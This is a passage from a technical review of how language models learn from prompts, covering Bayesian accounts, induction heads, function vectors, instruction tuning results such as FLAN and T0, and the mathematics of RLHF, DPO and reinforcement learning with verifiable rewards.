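The theory assumes that the task's concept appeared in the model's training data. In the tests on artificial text, examples from five new concepts did not help. But large models learned to tell apart the two writers in the messages from Kossen and colleagues. A defender of the theory can reply that "tell two authors apart" is a familiar concept and that the examples fill in the details. That is plausible, but if concepts can be so general, the theory rules out very little.

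The effect of example order is another difficulty for the Bayesian account. If the examples are independent once the task is known, a Bayesian learner should reach the same conclusion whatever their order. Kossen and colleagues showed models equal numbers of normal and flipped examples and found that predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. In the networks trained by Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed results by 10 to 40 points. A Bayesian learner that expected the task to change partway through a text would also give more weight to recent examples, so the lean towards recent examples is mainly evidence against the simple version of the account, which assumes one fixed task.

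The levelling-off with flipped labels is harder to explain. If the flipped rule has any prior probability, consistent evidence should eventually make it dominate, yet the models stayed less certain than with normal labels. Prompt length limited the number of examples, but the curves had flattened before reaching that limit.

Liu argues that the nonsense-label results contradict the theory, because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense labels as uninformative. This objection is weaker, because eight examples with nonsense labels are good evidence for a task whose answers are nonsense words, and a learner that considered such a task would behave much as the models did. Liu concedes that eight identical labels are strong Bayesian evidence for a task whose answer is always the same.

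Even if the theory predicts the outputs correctly, it does not describe how the network computes them. Some researchers have proposed that, as the network processes the prompt, it performs something like gradient descent, the usual training method, on the examples. Others have looked for the parts of real models that respond to examples.

### Induction heads

An attention head is a component that combines information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the network's internal state at the current token. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If A came before B earlier in the text and A now appears again, they raise the probability of B. This takes at least two heads, in different layers:

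1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's state a record of the token just before it. The state at B now includes the information that A came first.
2. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer compares it with these records. The match gives the position of B a high weight.
3. The induction head copies information about B from that position, which makes B more probable as the next token.

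According to Pan and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in small models in 2022, and Bansal and colleagues did so in large ones. The last line of the shop's prompt ends with "Category:", so the heads copy from the positions after each earlier "Category:" and raise the probability of "delivery", "returns" and "billing" together. This could explain how a model picks up the format and the allowed answers from a few examples, and it would work just as well with random labels. Simple copying does not explain how the model chooses "billing" for a message about a double charge.

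*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found partly separate attention heads for task recognition and task learning. The first group moves the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and the second moves it towards the correct label within that set. When the researchers disabled the first group, task recognition collapsed. Disabling the second mainly lowered accuracy. The researchers link induction heads to the first group. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that larger Qwen3 models had more heads carrying the rule from the examples, and that the number of these heads rose along with the influence of flipped labels.

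### Function vectors

A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from a network's internal activity, that can make the network perform a task without any examples. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe it as follows, for a task such as naming the capital of a country:

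1. Collect ten-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. For each attention head, record the output at the last token and average it over 100 prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples in other prompts, so that Japan might be paired with Santiago. These prompts no longer show the rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the output of one head with its average from the first step. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.
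4. Select the 20 heads with the highest scores across all tasks and add up their average outputs for this task. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the vector to the network's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, while it processes a prompt that lacks useful examples.

If the model now answers "Cairo" for Egypt, the vector must carry information about the task as a whole, because it wasn't built from any single answer. The third step also shows that the selected heads help cause the correct answer, rather than just correlating with it.

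Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions by replacing the ten examples with a short instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and the shuffled prompts with unrelated text or instructions for other tasks. They then compared the instruction vectors with the example-based ones across 50 simple datasets, in base and post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instruction nor examples.

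However, the two kinds of vector came from mostly different heads. Of the 20 best heads for each, only 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, but some of that benefit came from the stronger intervention, because adding the same vector twice sometimes did about as well. The evidence from the heads is therefore clearer, and it suggests that instructions and examples can lead to the same answer through partly different mechanisms. The Bayesian account can still describe the overall effect of both, but it would be wrong to assume that a single place in the network holds the task however the prompt expresses it.

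Vectors from examples worked in both base and post-trained models, while vectors from instructions worked much better after post-training. Post-training didn't change the number of shared heads, and it didn't make the activity in those heads more similar between examples and instructions. Davidson and colleagues concluded that post-training seems to add another way of inferring a task and to leave the way models infer it from examples largely unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter base model is a doubtful case, because its poor result with instruction vectors depended partly on the layer where the researchers added the vector.

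They also took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose almost to the level the same vectors produced in the post-trained models, but the Llama 3.2 models gained nothing or got slightly worse. The three base models could evidently do many of these tasks already but made poor use of the instruction. In OLMo 2, an open model family with saved copies from each training stage, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised tuning and again after DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

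## Does supervised instruction tuning raise zero-shot performance?

Supervised instruction tuning raises zero-shot performance in most experiments, often by a wide margin, and the gains extend to kinds of tasks that were not in the tuning data. The gains are small or negative on tests that only require finishing a sentence. Results for small models conflict, and the effect on few-shot scores depends partly on whether the tuning prompts contained examples.

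### FLAN and held-out task clusters

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, to produce FLAN. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of identifying the sentiment of one. For classification tasks, the prompt also listed the permitted answers. Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens in total, compared with 2.49 trillion in LaMDA-PT's original training text.

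The researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation or sentiment analysis, so that they could keep whole types of task out of the tuning data. Before testing on a cluster, they tuned a fresh copy of LaMDA-PT on the other clusters, excluding any that were closely related to the tested one. For example, they excluded paraphrase detection when testing on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

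Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and it beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10, although GPT-3 is larger. Both counts use the template that scored best on labelled development questions, so someone without labelled data could not have chosen it. GPT-3 was also trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

### LaMDA-PT before and after tuning

The comparison with LaMDA-PT is fairer because FLAN started from the same weights. The FLAN scores below are averages over the templates. They are percentages of correct answers, except that translation is scored by BLEU and WebNLG by word overlap with a reference text.

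| Test | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | LaMDA-PT few-shot | FLAN zero-shot | FLAN few-shot | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 41.3 | 1.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 36.7 | 2.2 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| WebNLG (turning data into sentences) | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 68.5 | 54.4 | 17.9 |
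| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 | −0.6 | −3.5 |

In the first four rows, the gap shrank because the zero-shot score rose while the few-shot score barely changed. On the first three tests, FLAN's zero-shot score almost exactly matched LaMDA-PT's few-shot score, as one would expect if tuning and examples both mainly get the model to attempt the task. On StoryCloze and ANLI, FLAN scored well above LaMDA-PT's few-shot score, so tuning must have done something more on those tests.

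Two features of the set-up limit what the table shows. LaMDA-PT responded poorly to natural instructions, so it was tested with GPT-3's prompts, which weren't adapted for it. Its 51.0% on SST-2 is no better than guessing, and a better zero-shot prompt might have raised it, as Reynolds and McDonell found for GPT-3's translations. The few-shot version of FLAN had examples in its tuning prompts as well as its test prompts, so the table doesn't show how tuning on zero-shot prompts alone would affect few-shot scores.

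Tuning was much less useful on tests that consisted of finishing a text. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. Scores fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande. The loss was much larger on ReCoRD, a reading test with a similar format. With one example, LaMDA-PT scored 87.6% and FLAN scored 77.0%. With none, FLAN scored 67.8%. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning does not help when an instruction is largely redundant.

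Examples still raised FLAN's average score in every task cluster. They helped most on tasks where the answer had to take a particular form, such as WebNLG, and on the factual questions in Natural Questions, where the score rose from 18.6% to 27.2%. They also made the choice of template matter less. But they lowered scores on some individual datasets, including ANLI and MultiRC, a reading test where the score fell from 74.5 to 69.2.

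### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Wei and colleagues also varied the tuning data. They held out three task clusters (inference, factual questions and common sense) and tuned on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Using more datasets per cluster also raised the score, by almost 10% on average. Using more templates per dataset made very little difference, which surprised the researchers because they had written ten per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to any one wording.

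FLAN's gains came partly from the instructions, not just from practice on many tasks, though the instructions mattered more for some tasks than others. The researchers tuned one model on bare pairs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." It averaged 37.3 on four held-out clusters when given FLAN's instructions at test time, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Another model, tuned with the name of the task and dataset before each input, averaged 46.6 with FLAN's instructions at test time and 47.0 with such names instead. Without instructions in tuning, the score on factual questions fell from 56.6 to 25.5. On inference, the model tuned and tested with dataset names beat FLAN by 60.2 to 56.2, but largely because of one dataset with only 56 test questions.

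Instruction tuning improved scores on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks. Later work makes this explanation doubtful.

### T0 and the conflict over small models

At about the same time, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and called it T0. They held out four types of task (inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and word meaning), tested a single model on all of them, and reported the median score across all their prompts. T0 beat its untuned version on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9, at about a sixteenth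 of GPT-3's size. A 3-billion-parameter version also gained from tuning.

T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and FLAN also did poorly on both. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about level with FLAN. Evidently, T0 could still complete the sentences and the instructions were interfering. Removing them made little difference on Winogrande, so the instructions can't fully explain the weak results on sentence completion.

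Webson and colleagues offered two reasons why tuning helped their small models but hurt FLAN's. The first is the base model. FLAN used LaMDA-PT, a decoder-only model that treats input and output as one continuous text and was trained to predict the next token. T0 used T5, which has a separate encoder that processes the whole input before a decoder generates the answer, and which was trained mainly to fill in missing stretches of text. The second reason is the variety of T0's prompts, written by 36 contributors who were encouraged to be creative. In one prompt, a website administrator asks whether two users have posted the same question, so that their posts can be merged. Raising the average number of prompts per dataset from 1 to 5.7 improved T0's median on 8 of the 11 datasets, whereas extra templates had hardly helped FLAN.

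A controlled comparison partly supports the first reason. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained models with six combinations of network design and training objective on 168 billion tokens each, then tuned them on T0's data. Before tuning, the decoder-only model trained on next-token prediction had the best zero-shot scores. After tuning, models that had learned by filling in missing text did best. The base model's training therefore affects how well it does after tuning, but that doesn't explain why tuning would make a model worse.

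Small decoder-only models can gain from instruction tuning. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) reports results for BLOOM, a multilingual family of decoder-only models, tuned on an enlarged version of T0's data. Zero-shot scores on held-out tasks rose even at 560 million parameters, and the gain grew with model size. However, BLOOM's average score was close to chance before tuning, so tuning could not have lowered it much. BLOOM was also tuned for 13 billion tokens, roughly 50 times as many as FLAN, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

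In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of T5 on up to 1,836 tasks, and their results fit poorly with the idea that small models run out of capacity. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which they had kept out of the tuning data. For every size except the smallest, the score was still rising with all 1,836 tasks. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,836 should have exceeded the capacity of one with 3 billion. The harm to FLAN's small models probably came from something particular to their base model or tuning recipe, though no experiment has identified the cause.

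Results for large models are consistent. *OPT-IML* (2022) reported clear improvements on four collections of tasks after instruction tuning decoder-only models with 30 and 175 billion parameters.

### Mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts in tuning

Most early tuning collections used only zero-shot prompts or only few-shot prompts. Longpre and colleagues found that adding as little as 5% few-shot prompts could greatly improve zero-shot scores, and that adding 10% or more zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. They had expected mixing to involve a trade-off, especially in small models. Results were best when few-shot prompts made up between 10% and 90% of the mixture. OpenAI had also mixed both when training InstructGPT but had not examined the effect.

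The scores below are for T5 with 3 billion parameters after tuning on different data. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks that were also kept out of the tuning data.

| Tuning data | MMLU zero-shot | MMLU few-shot | Gap | BIG-Bench Hard zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard few-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan Collection, mixed prompts | 50.3 | 52.4 | 2.1 | 26.2 | 39.3 | 13.1 |
| The same without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | −8.6 | 27.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
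| FLAN's 2021 data | 41.4 | 34.8 | −6.6 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 0.2 |
| T0's prompt collection, enlarged | 46.1 | 34.1 | −12.0 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 4.8 |

Examples in the prompt lowered the MMLU score by 8.6 points when the tuning data had no few-shot prompts, but raised it by 2.1 when few-shot prompts were included. The model tuned on the mixture also scored higher in both settings, by 3 points zero-shot and almost 14 few-shot. The table has no row for the untuned model, so it doesn't show whether tuning on zero-shot prompts alone lowered few-shot performance.

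Longpre and colleagues say that mixing few-shot prompts into the training data improves performance in every setting, which slightly overstates their results. Without those prompts, the zero-shot score was 1.4 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard and 3.1 points higher (38.9 compared with 35.8) on a group of tests that require written reasoning.

### Following instructions or learning the format?

A tuned model might score better only because it has learned what benchmark answers look like. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this with a 770-million-parameter T5, 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. They reduced each task description to a list of permitted labels, or removed it entirely if the task had free-text answers. Models tuned and tested this way did almost as well as models tuned and tested with full descriptions.

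Tuning on a single example per task raised classification accuracy from 12.8% to 43%, but picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6%. The share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. Dividing accuracy by that share gives about 47% before tuning and 44% after, so the model had become no better at choosing between labels, and all of the improvement came from attempting the task in the right format.

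This was an extreme case, with very little tuning data. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, clearly above guessing. The experiment with stripped-down descriptions is also limited evidence about zero-shot prompts, because each prompt still contained two solved examples from which the model could work out the task. Descriptions mattered more for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a broad set of instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. When Kung and Peng removed the descriptions at test time, Alpaca's score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, even with one example in the prompt.

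Format cannot explain T0's gains either. Webson and colleagues took the most probable of the permitted answers as each model's answer, so neither the tuned nor the untuned model could lose points over format. When Kung and Peng restricted T0's output to the permitted labels on their own test, its accuracy rose from 34.0%, which is worse than guessing, to 51.3%, so format errors had been making T0 look less able than it was.

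Still, a model can learn to follow instructions in general from training data that barely teach this skill. Hewitt (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that a base model learned to follow instructions when trained on answers alone, with the instructions removed. Training on instructions for one narrow kind of task, such as writing poems, also worked, and the resulting model could write a recipe that did not read like a poem. The base model must already have learned most of the link between requests and suitable answers. This agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that instruction vectors from post-trained models also worked in several base models.

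The objection applies more strongly to the choice of tests. Researchers must decide which tasks count as different, and Wei and colleagues admit that their task clusters are partly subjective. Webson and colleagues held out sentence completion partly because they thought it might be too similar to natural language inference. Benchmark tasks also differ from what people ask models to do, and OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of models tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

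### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models are harder to interpret because the tuned versions have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that comparing a few-shot base model with a tuned one is also uneven, since the base model sees a handful of relevant examples and the tuned model may have trained on thousands.

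Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report the opposite pattern to FLAN's. They tested models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Without examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the instruction-tuned version solved about 58%. With eight examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base model scored higher without examples in six of eight base and instruction-tuned pairs.

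These figures are weak evidence that tuning lowers zero-shot ability. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct, which favours models whose attempts vary. Each of the base models' attempts began with a different likely first token, while the tuned models' attempts were sampled at random. The scores also depended heavily on how answers were marked. On another mathematics test, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version under one grader, but only 0.8 higher under another. A model that solves over 90% of the GSM8K problems after seeing eight examples has probably not lost its mathematical ability.

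*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned models equalled or beat their base versions in every family it compared, though all the models did poorly on its benchmark. On several tasks, tuning raised the score from zero, which suggests that the base model had not been giving usable answers. Scores fell on a few tasks in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, isolate supervised tuning, although on a single subject. They first worked out what happens in a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention. Each task is a hidden list of weights θ, and each example pairs an input x with y = θ·x plus noise. Before tuning, the network estimates θ from the examples and, with none, always predicts zero. Tuning all its weights on zero-shot prompts for one task, θ₀, leads to a solution that amounts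 to

prediction = [θ₀·x + Σ (θ₀·xᵢ + yᵢ/w)] / (k + 1)

where the sum runs over the k examples and w is any positive constant. With no examples, the prediction is θ₀·x, as it should be. With many, the new input contributes only a small fraction of the total and the rest averages out to about zero. The network has stored the task but no longer compares the new input with the examples, so they only dilute the answer. Tuning only the value matrix, which controls what the network copies from each position, largely avoids this because it leaves the comparison intact.

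The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that had already been through post-training. Lee and colleagues tuned it on zero-shot humanities questions from MMLU. Tuning all the weights improved zero-shot accuracy in the humanities but lowered accuracy with seven examples. Tuning only the value matrices gave a similar zero-shot gain and preserved the seven-shot score. Adding few-shot prompts to the value-matrix tuning raised seven-shot accuracy in the humanities but lowered it in science and mathematics. In the Flan Collection, few-shot prompts did not lower MMLU accuracy, perhaps because the training examples came from more than 1,800 tasks.

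## How does RLHF change a model's response to a bare instruction?

RLHF makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people prefer and less likely to produce those they reject, including outputs that don't attempt the task. Base models often don't attempt the task when given only an instruction, so RLHF should help most with zero-shot prompts. Researchers disagree about whether it also gives a model new abilities.

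### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers. The training had three steps:

1. **Supervised tuning.** The contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts served as training data for ordinary supervised instruction tuning.
2. **Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs. A network with 6 billion parameters learned to predict these rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.
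3. **Reinforcement learning.** The tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward model learns from pairs. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

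−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all the pairs. Here r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If the preferred answer's reward is 2 points higher, the model predicts that a rater would choose it with a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The trained reward model matched its raters' choices about 72% of the time, which is about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

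Reinforcement learning then maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(x′)]

E is an average, π_RL is the model in training, and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from. The first average is over the prompts x and the model's own answers y. The logarithm is positive when an answer has become more probable than under the supervised model, and its average is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The coefficient β, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 0.02, controls the size of the penalty for this drift. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce odd text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

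In the last term, x′ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets how heavily training rewards the model for still predicting such passages well. Plain PPO sets γ to zero, while the PPO-ptx variant sets it to 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues added PPO-ptx because plain PPO had lowered scores on several public benchmarks. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

### One training step with two possible answers

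Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and the supervised model has only two possible outputs. It writes a story with probability 0.2 and a list of further writing prompts with probability 0.8. The reward model gives the story 2 points and the list 0, so the average reward is 0.4.

A simple gradient step changes the network's internal score for each output by the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With a step size of 1, the story's score rises by 0.2 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.32 and the list's score falls by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives 0.32 for the story and 0.68 for the list. PPO works on the tokens of sampled answers and limits the size of each change, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

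The KL penalty has no effect on this first step, since the two models are still identical. It grows as they move apart, and the objective without the γ term reaches its maximum at

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, the story's final probability would be 0.65. With β = 0.02 it would be almost exactly 1, although real training may stop before reaching the maximum. An answer that the supervised model could never produce would stay at zero, however high its reward.

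Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to derive DPO. They solved it for the reward and put the result into the reward model's loss, where Z(x) cancels out. This leaves

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)])

which contains only probabilities from the language model π and its starting point. This is why DPO needs no separate reward model. Each update favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, most strongly when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. PPO scores new answers as the model changes, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. If none of the rejected answers is a list of writing prompts, DPO gets no direct evidence that such a list is a bad response.

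### Why this should help with zero-shot prompts

Bare instructions were much more common in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning than in its supervised stage. The reinforcement learning prompts all came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model, and most stated the task as an instruction. Their median length was 62 tokens, which leaves little room for examples, though some customers did include a few. The median prompt in the supervised stage had 283 tokens, and many prompts were few-shot. For these, contractors had written an instruction with several solved cases, and Ouyang and colleagues used each case in turn as the question, with others as examples.

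Raters were asked to judge whether an output followed the user's intention, and their form had a box for outputs that failed to follow the correct instruction or task. The reward model learned only from the rankings, but an output that ignored the task would normally rank low. RLHF should therefore make the model attempt the task more often. Supervised tuning does this too, but only by showing the model good answers. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own outputs, so it can also make the mistakes in them less likely.

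Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing prompts, including one about a child with an imaginary friend who lets him travel through time, while InstructGPT wrote a story about the frog. GPT-3's output was in French and on a related theme, so it was probably continuing the request as if it were the first item in a list of exercises.

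In another example, the prompt asked what a list in a piece of code was for, and GPT-3 responded by adding four multiple-choice options. It answered the question in about half of its attempts, so the failure was partly chance. The researchers chose both prompts to illustrate the difference, but they didn't select among the outputs. InstructGPT succeeded with the French prompt even though about 96% of its post-training data was in English, but it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. InstructGPT had also been through supervised tuning, so neither example isolates the effect of RLHF.

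### Context distillation

It is also possible to train a model to behave without a prompt as it previously did with one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first got Anthropic's base models to act as assistants by starting every prompt with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total. This worked, but the conversations took up space in the prompt and required extra computation. The researchers then trained a copy of the model to give the same next-token probabilities without the conversations as the original gave with them, a method they called context distillation. Its loss is

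D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the long prompt, X is ordinary text from a large collection, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy and D_KL is the KL divergence.

Training a model on the conversations would have a different effect from putting them in its prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Training on the list makes a model more likely to produce such lists, but does not lead it to predict 64 at the start of a new text. Context distillation preserves the effect of having the text in the prompt. It may lose a little quality, since contractors preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

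If C is a set of solved examples, a successfully distilled model should score about as well zero-shot as the original model does few-shot, but it could do nothing that the original couldn't already do with the examples. RLHF does not have this built-in limit, because it trains the model to earn high rewards rather than to reproduce its own earlier behaviour.

### New abilities or better access to old ones?

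Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned LIMA from a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43%.

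The result shows that a small amount of data can produce a good assistant, but it is weak evidence about what RLHF would have added to LIMA, because the models in each comparison had different base models. Ratings of general helpfulness may also miss differences in ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and, separately, on 1,000 examples for a single task. The task-specific models did much better on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. This counts against the idea that style is all a model needs to learn, though 1,000 examples could hardly teach mathematics from scratch.

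Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took a post-trained model's answers and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the text up to that point. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. The largest differences were in words such as "Thank" and "However", and in refusals. These percentages overstate how similar the models would seem to a user, because the base model always had the beginning of a good answer to continue from. On its own, it might have gone wrong at the first token and written another question.

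Lin and colleagues also tried to replace post-training with a prompt, a method they called URIAL. The prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three questions with polite, well-organised answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 3.70 out of 5 for helpfulness with a simple zero-shot template and 4.72 with URIAL. The official chat model, trained with RLHF, scored 4.50. Part of the gain came from the examples' style. On the 7-billion-parameter model, plainly written examples raised the helpfulness score from 3.05 to only 3.32, while URIAL raised it to 4.22.

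These results did not hold up well on a wider range of models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The table compares some of their results for base models given the URIAL prompt with those for the official post-trained versions.

| Model | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, post-trained | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, post-trained |
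|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won only on the first turn, and only for the first two models in the table, both of which Lin and colleagues had also tested. Its second-turn scores were weak partly because the prompt contained only single-turn examples. Two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below 7.73. Adding more examples helped on the first turn, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

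Other results from Zhao and colleagues support the view that base models already have much of the ability. With no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling lowered the base model's score much more than the post-trained model's. The examples had to be good, however. When the researchers paired each of six questions with the answer to another, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, a far larger drop than Min and colleagues had found with random labels in classification.

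Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how much extra information a model needs to reach a given score on a task, defined as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score given access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to bring the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

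The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little further difference. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use. But the best achievable score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, also rose, from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it. Some of that increase may come from training on the test's training problems, which were part of the post-training data. The measured program lengths are also only upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

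*Represented but misread* (2026) partly supports the hypothesis with evidence from inside the network. From the middle layers onward, swapping the internal states for a text between base and post-trained copies of a model did not change the model's judgment. In some models, though, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model gives its answer.

### Can reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve?

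Most of the work on this question since 2025 concerns RLVR, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, so it bears only indirectly on RLHF. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 60% greatly helps someone who asks only once, even though the model could already find the solution.

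Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models did better on a single attempt after RLVR in mathematics, coding and questions about images. With tens or hundreds of attempts, however, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25.

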